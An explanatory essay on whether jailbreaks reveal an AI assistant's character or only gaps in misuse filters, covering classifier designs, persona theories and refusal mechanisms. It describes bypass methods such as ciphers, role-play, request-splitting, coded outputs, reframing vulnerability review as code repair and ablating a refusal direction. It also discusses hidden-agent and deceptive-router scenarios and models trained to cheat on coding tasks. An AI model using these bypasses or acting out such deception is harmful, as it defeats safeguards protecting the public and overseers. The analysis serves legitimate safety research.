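# Do Jailbreaks Measure the Depth of an AI Assistant's Persona or Only the Reach of Its Misuse Filters?

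## Filters, refusals, the assistant persona and the model beneath

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer trained it not to do or built filters to prevent. The models discussed here are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, which generate text and increasingly operate computers. Developers use several defenses at once to stop people from misusing them, above all for malware and biological weapons, but skilled testers keep getting past these defenses.

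People disagree about what a successful jailbreak shows about the model. Some take it as proof that the polite assistant is a thin layer over something else, while others see an ordinary security failure with no bearing on the model's character. Which view is right depends on which of the deployed system's several parts failed.

### From request to answer

An input filter checks a request before the model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. These misuse filters are classifiers, programs that sort exchanges into allowed and dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the filters around Claude Fable 5, a model open to the general public, as smaller AI systems that detect both requests for restricted biology work and harmful outputs. When one fires, a less capable model takes over. Bricken, Murag and Grace explain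 in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026) that these checks run on every request and that a block can come before any output or partway through an answer. If it comes partway through, the second model can continue from the unfinished text.

Some filters look inside the model while it works, so the order of filter, model, filter is a simplification. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage filter against cyberattacks. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to hacking. A separate language model then assesses that traffic, and its output and the probe's together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

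The model has its own defences. Training teaches it to decline some requests, and "refusal" means this trained response rather than a block by a filter. The operator can also add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the conversation starts. On Anthropic's chat site, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists much the same layers (trained refusals, system-level classifiers) and adds detection of abusers after the fact. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the gain to new training techniques. The gain is in the model itself, so it would remain if OpenAI switched off every classifier.

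A model's refusal and a classifier's block can look the same from outside. Anthropic's API returns the stop code "refusal" for both, and developers can identify a classifier's block only by checking a separate field. A tester who counts stop codes is therefore counting two different defences together.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 provide the clearest evidence that misuse filters are separate from the assistant's persona. The two models have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a network) and differ only in their safeguards, which are looser for the vetted users of Mythos. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its filters measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the models that take over blocked requests answered some that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

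The same arrangement can distort an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour. The security firm Gray Swan ran a strong automated attacker against Fable 5.1 in coding tasks, hiding instructions in material that the model had to read. The attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts when Anthropic's dedicated detectors for such hidden instructions were off. Every success came through the fallback model, the older Claude Opus 4.8. The attack failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The headline figure therefore reflects Opus 4.8's behaviour rather than Fable 5.1's character.

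### How a network comes to have an assistant in it

Training has two broad phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, such as articles, code, novels and forum arguments, and the result is called the base model. To continue a conversation between two people plausibly, it has to track what each of them knows and wants and how each one talks, so it learns to write as many different characters. During post-training, the developer adjusts the network on dialogues between a User and an Assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate answers and discouraging harmful ones. This produces the assistant persona, the character that speaks by default in a chat. The underlying model is the whole network, which can still produce many other kinds of text.

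Researchers in this field use "persona" loosely. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona, since the person and the situation together predict the behaviour. A change in behaviour, such as compliance with an odd request, therefore doesn't prove a change of persona.

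In February 2026 Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic gave the general picture a name, the persona selection model, and a more exact form. Pretraining leaves the network with a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant might be like: kind, rude, manipulative. Each training example then acts as evidence. If h is one such hypothesis, and the developer trains the network to give response y to prompt x, the weight of h changes roughly as in Bayes' rule:

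P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) · P(y | x, h)

Each training example shifts weight toward the hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted the response. After many examples, the distribution is concentrated on a narrow family of helpful Assistants, but the content of a conversation can still shift it. The same updating explains why models that researchers trained only to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who plants vulnerabilities is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training raised the weight of malicious Assistants.

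Two later studies support the idea that post-training works with material already present. A persona vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that strengthens or weakens a trait when researchers push along it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted such vectors from early stages of pretraining and found that they still steered the post-trained model. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models only on third-person stories about human characters, with no description of the Assistant, and found that the Assistant could still take on the characters' traits and habits.

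Marks and colleagues nonetheless consider the strict Bayesian version somewhat too strong. Post-trained models contain some internal features that their base models lack (under 1% in one comparison), and these often concern behaviours such as refusal. They also warn that the evidence so far may overstate how much of the finished model is inherited character, because features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret (a streetlight effect).

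### What else might be in the model

According to the persona selection model, the Assistant's traits largely determine what users see. Marks and colleagues leave open whether those traits determine everything users see, and they arrange the possible answers along a spectrum.

The view at one end of the range is called the shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that internet drawings show wearing a smiling mask. On this view, the network itself has goals, possibly quite alien ones, and plays the Assistant to pursue them. It could distort the Assistant's behavior at any time, or stop playing the Assistant in some extreme situation that training never covered. Knowing the Assistant thoroughly would then not be enough to predict what the system will do.

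The opposite view compares the network to an operating system, or to the laws of physics in a simulated world. The network runs characters but has no goals of its own, so any goal pursuit in the output belongs to a character. Post-training may add light modifications, such as a learned block on sexual content, without creating a new agent.

The router view falls between these two. On this view, post-training has produced a simple mechanism that selects which persona speaks, and its selections can serve an aim that no persona holds. Suppose a developer trains a model to be knowledgeable but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The training could produce an Assistant who lies, or a router that switches to a persona whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. The user gets a false picture either way, but in the second case an auditor who searched the personas for dishonesty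 would find none. However, the router is crude compared with the personas, its "goal" should be easy to guess from the training, and every stretch of text still comes from some persona.

Other possibilities are less monstrous. Another human-like character might be playing the Assistant, faithfully or not. Or the network might be generating a story in which a good assistant goes bad, in which case the danger would come from the plot rather than from any character's psychology.

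The evidence is mixed. Outside the chat format, post-trained models mostly behave like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue markers, it treated the line as part of a data file and completed the file. A shoggoth with firm aims of its own might show them in such settings, but generally no such aims appear. One exception is an experiment in which researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the *user's* side of a conversation where a coin toss would decide between a pleasant task and a repugnant one. It wrote the result that led to the pleasant task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The preference was systematic across 50 versions of the experiment, while the base model stayed near even odds.

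So the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant is not speaking. Someone who holds the shoggoth view can say the network has absorbed those preferences as its own, while someone who holds the operating system view can answer that the Assistant's traits have carried over to the other characters. Marks and colleagues do not think the observations settle much, which seems right because both views can explain the coin toss.

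The theoretical argument for the operating-system end is that reusing what the network already has is easier than growing a new agent. Pretraining has already given it flexible machinery for simulating people who pursue goals, and post-training calls for behaviour that a decent and knowledgeable person could show. But agency without personas is certainly possible, since networks with no pretraining have learned superhuman chess and Go by trial and error. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* acknowledges that longer and more intensive post-training could make future systems less persona-like. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and the company's researchers had not noticed the theory's predictions getting worse, though they describe that as an impression.

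### Three readings of a successful jailbreak

Suppose a tester obtains a dangerous answer. On the *displacement* reading, the answer came from something other than the assistant, either another character or the base model's plain continuation of text. On the *deception* reading, the assistant answered and acted on its usual values but was wrong about the facts, like an honest pharmacist who fills a forged prescription. On the *gap* reading, the request fell outside what the filters or trained refusals covered, and the attack need not have displaced or misled the assistant.

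The transcript alone often fits all of them, and a layered system can fail in more than one way in the same exchange. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that sophisticated attackers use this kind of ambiguity to pass off dangerous work as research. A good cover story may get past the classifier and also persuade the assistant. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* also acknowledges that the classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that users can sometimes trick them with unusual prompts. Attacks built on meaningless strings fit the scheme badly. Marks and colleagues suspect that these attacks corrupt the network's rendering of the Assistant rather than replace it.

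Still, the readings make different predictions. A developer who can run the same weights without the filters can test the gap reading by giving the model the plain request. If the model complies, the filter was the only obstacle and the attack did not need to alter the persona. If it refuses the plain request but accepts the disguised one, deception is the first explanation to consider. Displacement should also leave traces in the values and manner of the text or in the model's internal activity.

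### Three senses of persona depth

Persona depth is how far the assistant persona governs the model's behaviour across all inputs. People who call the persona shallow may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

Jailbreaks may mean that other characters keep a lot of weight after post-training, which shifts the distribution over characters without eliminating the alternatives. A one-line instruction is usually enough to make a model play a pirate. Even then, some of the assistant may remain. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, 22 roles and had it judge in each role whether it had written various short news summaries. For roles far from the assistant, such as the dragon or Shakespeare, the best predictor of the verdict was how the model's uncertainty about the text in that role compared with its uncertainty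 as the assistant. When other roles were tried as the baseline for this comparison, the assistant still ranked among the top three of 23 candidates for seven of the eight most distinctive roles. The finding is correlational and concerns text recognition, so it does not directly show which requests the model would agree to in those roles.

A second meaning is reach, the range of contexts in which the assistant's traits still hold. The evidence on reach is newer and more direct, though it comes from small models. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a system prompt that told it to accept every harmful request. It accepted 76.1% of them, having accepted none in its original state. They then retrained a copy to accept every harmful request when it had no system prompt, and told that copy to refuse. It still accepted 26.2%. In both cases, the model's default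 disposition only partly survived an explicit contrary instruction.

Zhao and colleagues' main experiment tested when a trained habit spreads. They taught two small models four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tasks, each under 15 different system prompts, which made 120 retrained models. They defined a behaviour's narrowness as its strength under the prompt used in training minus its average strength under the other prompts. Narrowness rose with the distance, in the model's internal activity, between the persona that the training prompt evoked and the default persona. The correlation was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. In a supporting intervention, the researchers taught a "playful" persona to answer as the default one does before training it to flatter users. This reduced the narrowness of the flattery from 26.0 to 5.6, while matching the playful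 persona to other characters reduced it less. They conclude that a shared default persona underlies the local ones and influences them. If that holds for frontier models, both good and bad traits in the assistant should carry over to other characters to some extent.

The third meaning of depth concerns whether there is agency outside every character, the question that divides the shoggoth view from the operating system view. This is independent of weight and reach. A network could have no hidden agent and still make hundreds of characters easy to summon, which would make its persona shallow by weight. Or the assistant could respond in every context anyone has tried while a hidden agent decided when to let it. A jailbreak that produces a villain is evidence about weight and reach, but taken alone it doesn't indicate that a hidden agent wanted the villain to appear.

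### What a test of the assistant verifies

These distinctions matter because safety testing consists largely of talking to the assistant, or giving it tasks, and watching what it does. The alignment tests in Anthropic's system card focus on Mythos 5.1 itself, under a variety of system prompts and software set-ups, and treat the filters as a side issue. For the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic assessed Mythos and expected Fable to be similarly aligned because the underlying model is the same. That inference is sound as far as the weights are concerned, but it does not settle the verification question, which is whether verifying the assistant persona also verifies everything else the weights can produce.

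According to *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, aligning the persona is insufficient if the shoggoth view is nearer the truth, because something else drives the behaviour. If the operating-system view is nearer, work on the persona may be most of what developers need. Even then, they would have a good deal to check, because a network with no hidden agent can still produce dangerous characters, and a tester who has seen only the assistant does not know how easily a user, or a long and unusual task, can bring them out.

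Tests can also miss what the assistant itself will do. After assessing a set of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests, including a faulty hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted bounds. A model can fail this test without being attacked or adopting another persona.

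## What misuse filters catch and miss

A misuse filter can fail while the assistant persona stays as its developer trained it. So before treating a jailbreak as evidence about the model's character, it helps to know what the developer built the filter to stop and which requests tend to get past it.

### From a written policy to a block

Anthropic has published the most detail about how such a filter works. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter based on a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English for what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of household chemicals and forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted ones. Without the list of permitted topics, the filter blocks far too many harmless questions.

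The researchers next turn the rules into training examples. A language model with no refusal training writes requests and answers for every category in the constitution. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks. They also add a large pool of harmless requests. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate fresh examples.

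The researchers use this data to train two language models as classifiers. One checks the user's input. The other scores the answer as the model writes it, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). After each token it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer at token k if

P(whole answer harmful | t₁, …, t_k) > θ

Lowering the threshold θ catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. Sharma and colleagues searched for the settings that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was that the filters could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on a public collection of real multi-turn conversations. Crossing the threshold ended the answer in their system, whereas in Claude Fable 5 it hands the request to a weaker model.

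The first prototype was very hard to break. Over two months, 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with up to $15,000 on offer for a universal jailbreak. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site, so it wasn't a usable product. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but a bug had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier fired, so that success was evidence about neither the persona nor the classifier.

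Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a later, more practical version of the filters. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, they cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. Anthropic then opened a filtered model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for dangerous words.

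### The 2026 successor

Those tests used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the design and found that it was weak because it checked the input and the output separately. Some attackers scattered pieces of a request through a longer, harmless-looking text and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model answer in coded or metaphorical language, which can look harmless to a classifier that checks only the answer. The researchers replaced the input check with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the request. This cut the rate of serious breaks per attempt by more than half, but the filter needed 50% more computation.

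To reduce the cost, they put a cheap check in front of the expensive one, as in Fable 5.1's filter against cyberattacks. The cheap check never blocks anything itself, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone. In the final version this first check is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activity at each token and turns it into a probability:

p_t = σ(w · a_t + b)

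Here a_t is the activity, w and b are learned numbers, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already computed a_t while writing its answer.

Training the probe was harder because each label applied to a whole exchange. If two conversations shared a harmless opening and only one turned harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on that opening. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it could still score the opening as harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not cause the probe to flag an exchange. When the probe flags an exchange, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scores it as well. The system then combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

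Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. Here, a serious break is an attack that got more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Filter's computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious breaks found | Share of ordinary traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
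| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computing. Anthropic estimates that it uses about 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, but it measures that drop from the 0.38% refusal rate published for the 2025 design. When the researchers rebuilt that design, it blocked only 0.073% of harmless requests, so the new architecture accounts for only part of the drop.

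The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious breaks, and the testers found one. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design in the third row, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. These filters probably make universal jailbreaks hard to find, which is Anthropic's stated aim.

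### Why requests get through

A filter covers only the subjects in its policy. The classifiers in both papers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it listed the subjects its classifiers covered as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competitor). None of these classifiers applies to a request for a defamatory article, so the model's own training has to stop it. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had no filter that blocked cyberattacks. The same hacking jailbreak therefore tests only the model on Opus 4.6 but also tests a filter on Fable 5.

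The filter is also usually a smaller model than the one it protects. In the two-stage design, the stronger classifier came from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the weaker was about a third of its size, yet they guarded the much larger Claude Opus 4. An attacker can look for a code or riddle that only the large model can solve. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five different sizes, the larger ones caught more attacks. Probes narrow the gap because they draw on the large model's own processing. They also tend to make different mistakes from a separate classifier, which helps explain why the two together did better than either alone.

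Filters also miss undisguised requests, because harmless and harmful work often require the same skill. Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines and captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with the captopril research could look very much like a request for help with a poison.

Anthropic blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. For Fable 5, this margin was so wide at launch that almost no biology questions reached the model. In August 2026 the company added detailed exceptions for benign uses to the biology classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier. The number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Because of the change to the classifier, many people who asked about a lab result or a symptom got an answer from Fable 5 that they would not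 have got in June.

Filters also skew the sample of jailbreaks people hear about. Sharma and colleagues noticed that several famous techniques were missing from their testers' successful attacks. These techniques leave the harmful request clearly visible and work well against models without filters. The most successful reports relied on rewording a question until it sounded innocent, or on drawing out very long answers that scored points with the automatic grader. If no one breaks a filtered product by moving the model into another character, the filter may have blocked attempts that the model might have complied with.

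### The answering model still has to decode the request

An attacker who hides a request from the filter can't hide it completely from the model, because the model has to interpret the request to answer it usefully. The model's trained refusals could still apply at that point. If the model answers anyway, the filter's failure to block the exchange doesn't explain why the model complied.

In the test with machine-written attacks, Sharma and colleagues first discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without refusal training, so a capable model could decode all the prompts that remained. With the filters off, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of them, which means that in most cases it understood the request and complied. OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that trained refusals have improved since that 2024 model, but the same reasoning applies to any model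 with a filter in front of it.

Another of their experiments may understate how much refusal training matters. The researchers took a sample of prompts from the bounty programme and removed the defences one at a time. A model without refusal training gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and refusal training lowered this only to 14%. An input classifier brought it down to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. But the testers had written these prompts to get past classifiers, and the researchers suspect that the testers often changed the meaning of the question in doing so. That would explain why even the model without refusal training gave so few harmful answers, since the assistant may often have had little to refuse.

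Disguising an attack can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult multiple-choice science questions under two attacks that split up the request and obscured the output. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, while guessing would score about 25%. An attack can therefore get past every defence and still produce a poor answer. The researchers do not find this very reassuring, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

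On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, a probe of Claude Sonnet 4's internal activity did almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell to about 1.4%. So the network's activity often contains a readable sign of danger even while the assistant is complying. But the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. It may partly be detecting the subject of chemistry or biology, which would tell us little about whether the assistant recognised a request as wrong. Anthropic's comparison of this signal to the model's gut intuitions may therefore be too generous.

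### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the export controls

In June 2026 a filter miss became a matter for the US government. On 9 June, Anthropic had released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and the less heavily filtered Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5's extra filters were developed from the company's earlier classifiers. In launch tests, an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. In another external test, Fable 5 had complied with none of the harmful single-turn hacking requests, with or without any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short trial.

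On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. The order barred foreign nationals from accessing the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report because Anthropic asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. When Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, they asked it for repairs instead, then used a manual, multi-step process to turn the output into scripts that tested the patches. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so the repairs also revealed where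 the flaws were.

Moussouris thought this was far too minor to justify the controls, and denied that it was a bypass. People who defend computer systems fix bugs and test the fixes every day. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reported that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for the ban to be reversed. The letter shows how much defenders valued the models, but it's weak evidence about the technical finding because, by Moussouris's own account, the colleagues who signed had not read the Amazon report.

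Anthropic's own account, from 30 June, supports most of this but makes the finding somewhat more serious, because in one case Fable 5 produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws in the report. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. An attacker would therefore have gained little from Fable 5 that other models didn't already offer.

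Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic officials told the government that the finding did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. In a later statement, the company called it a bypass and a borderline case, in which the researchers reached low-risk behaviour that the filters were supposed to block as a precaution. The later description seems more accurate, because the filter missed something it was meant to catch, though not something very dangerous.

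Anthropic fixed the problem with a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles others. The security researcher Stanislav Fort made this point about OpenAI's repairs to a different model, saying that patching closes the specific attacks testers found but leaves the category open (Kahn, 2026, *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6*).

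Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The first prediction looks too strong given the 99% figure. The second held up better, since Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In a later post, Moussouris still objected to "trigger-happy guardrails".

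Anthropic then changed the policy. *Made with Fable 5.1* announces that the next version, Fable 5.1, is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, although requests to write exploits still go to a weaker model. The cyber filters should interrupt users of Anthropic's coding tool about 60% less often per session. When asked directly, Fable 5.1 will now do most of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do in June.

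### What the episode shows about the persona

The jailbreak shows very little about the depth of the assistant's persona, because the assistant never had to act out of character. It was asked to repair faulty code and did so, as a helpful assistant would.

Moussouris writes that the researchers gave the original review request to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus, and mentions a refusal only from Fable 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so most likely a filter blocked the request and the assistant would have been willing to do the review. If so, the assistant was willing both times, and rewording the request affected only the filter. This closely matches the gap reading from the previous section.

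Anthropic's use of a classifier to repair the fault is weaker evidence than it may seem that the fault lay outside the assistant's character. Retraining a classifier is presumably much quicker than retraining a frontier model, so a developer in a hurry might use one even for a fault of character. The comparison with Mythos 5 is better evidence, and so is Anthropic's later decision to allow vulnerability searches. Anthropic is unlikely to have made the behaviour publicly available one version later if it had considered it a defect of character.

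After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily others could find the technique. These criteria are sensible for deciding how fast to respond, but none of them concerns which part of the system failed. Severity on this scale therefore doesn't show how deep the persona is, since an attack that replaced the assistant with a villain who knew nothing useful would score low, while one that slipped a dangerous request past a filter to an unsuspecting assistant could score very high.

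### Taking the ability out of the model

A developer can enforce a filter only on copies of the model that it controls. Once it publishes the weights, other people can run the model without the filter. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, faced this problem in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes growing fears that more autonomous AI would greatly increase hacking. Moonshot chose to make the model itself less capable of hacking.

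Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. Maier (2026) adds in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it.

How much ability a developer can remove this way may depend on the stage of training at which it tries. Maier infers that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If that's right, the network probably kept whatever it had learned about hacking during pretraining. General skill at programming also helps with hacking, and Moonshot had no reason to remove that. The weights can be downloaded from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, so someone with enough computing power and suitable data could try to train the missing skills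 back in.

Removing an ability has an advantage over filters and refusals because it doesn't depend on recognising a bad request. It works equally well whether a jailbreak deceives the assistant, makes the model play a different character or has it simply continue a text, since a network that can't write exploits won't produce a working one in any of these cases. But defenders lose the ability too.

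It also makes failed jailbreaks harder to interpret. If an attacker gets only useless code from a model like this, the assistant may have resisted the jailbreak, or it may have complied but been unable to write working code.

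## How a model refuses, and whether refusal is part of its character

Even when a request gets past the filters, the model may refuse it because of its training. These refusals usually sound principled. They might express the assistant's values, as a decent chemist's refusal to help a poisoner would express the chemist's. Or they might come from a mechanism in the network that reacts to dangerous requests and has little to do with the rest of the assistant's character.

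If an assistant refuses because of its values, it should be hard to remove its refusals without changing its behaviour elsewhere, and an assistant that turned malicious should stop refusing to do harm. If a separate mechanism produces the refusals, they could change while the rest of its character stayed the same, or the reverse. A jailbreak that only bypassed this mechanism would reveal about as little of the assistant's character as a misuse filter's failure to catch a harmful request.

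### Two causes of failure

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request that makes these goals conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction that looks harmless. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model may learn to read an obscure encoding without seeing any examples of refusals in it.

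They built attacks on each principle and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts, including all 32 in a set based on the companies' own safety tests. When they reversed the instructions in one of the competing-objectives attacks, it failed on every prompt, which suggests that the attack had worked because the model obeyed those particular instructions.

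Those models are long out of date, and developers have since trained against such attacks, as OpenAI did with Astra. But the second cause has some newer support. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested attacks that combine several techniques, and its results supported the theory that a model can resist each technique alone but fail when the combination goes beyond what its safety training covered.

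Jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives don't tell us much about whether refusal is a separate filter, since a well-meaning person can also give in to pressure to be helpful. Mismatched generalisation is harder to reconcile with the view that refusals express values, because someone who objects to poisoning people objects to it in every language they can read. However, a model might decode a disguised request well enough to answer it without recognising that it is dangerous, and then it would have no reason to refuse, whatever its values. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell whether it missed the danger or recognised it and answered anyway.

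### The refusal direction

As a language model processes text, it attaches a long list of numbers to each token, and each layer of the network updates the list. These numbers are the model's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the activations that harmful and harmless prompts produce. If H is a set of harmful prompts, B a set of harmless ones and a(x) the activations for prompt x at a given layer and position, the refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

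r = (1/|H|) Σ_{x∈H} a(x) − (1/|B|) Σ_{x∈B} a(x)

Each set had 128 prompts. The researchers took the activations from the formatting tokens between the user's request and the model's answer. They calculated r at each of these tokens in every layer, then kept the version that controlled refusal best while disturbing other behaviour least.

With r̂ as the same direction scaled to length one, they could remove the direction from the activations or add it:

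- removal: a′ = a − r̂(r̂ · a)
- addition: a′ = a + r

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports experiments on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers removed one direction from the models' internal activations, the models stopped refusing most of the harmful requests in a set of 100. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

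The models otherwise seemed much the same. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic mostly changed by less than the margin of error. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by between 1 and 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues think it fell because the test includes topics such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models learn to refuse.

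Their most relevant evidence about character comes from an appendix on one model, Llama 3 8B. Its answers to ordinary requests looked essentially the same after the removal. When the researchers asked which of five requests it should reject, it picked the same three as before, but its explanations no longer made sense. For example, the reason it gave for rejecting a request for a weapon was that the request was factual and didn't call for a creative response. So the model could still identify what the assistant ought to refuse after losing most of its tendency to refuse. That fits the gate view well, although the evidence is only a handful of examples.

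The direction doesn't account for every refusal, even in these older models. On another set of harmful requests, removing it from Llama 2 7B produced forbidden answers 79.9% of the time without a system prompt but only 22.6% with the developer's default one, which contains safety guidelines. In the 70B version, the same prompt reduced the rate from 62.9% to 4.4%. Qwen's models, whose default prompt is minimal, showed no such difference. Further tests suggested that the wording of the prompts didn't fully explain this contrast between the model families. Still, at least in Llama 2, a system prompt could keep the model refusing after the main mechanism was removed.

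### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what their direction represented, and that it could be refusal or something like "danger" that leads to refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

They looked at two positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's request and the last formatting token before the answer. At the first position, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model accepted them. At the second, requests clustered by whether the model was about to accept or refuse, so harmful requests that it would accept clustered with harmless ones.

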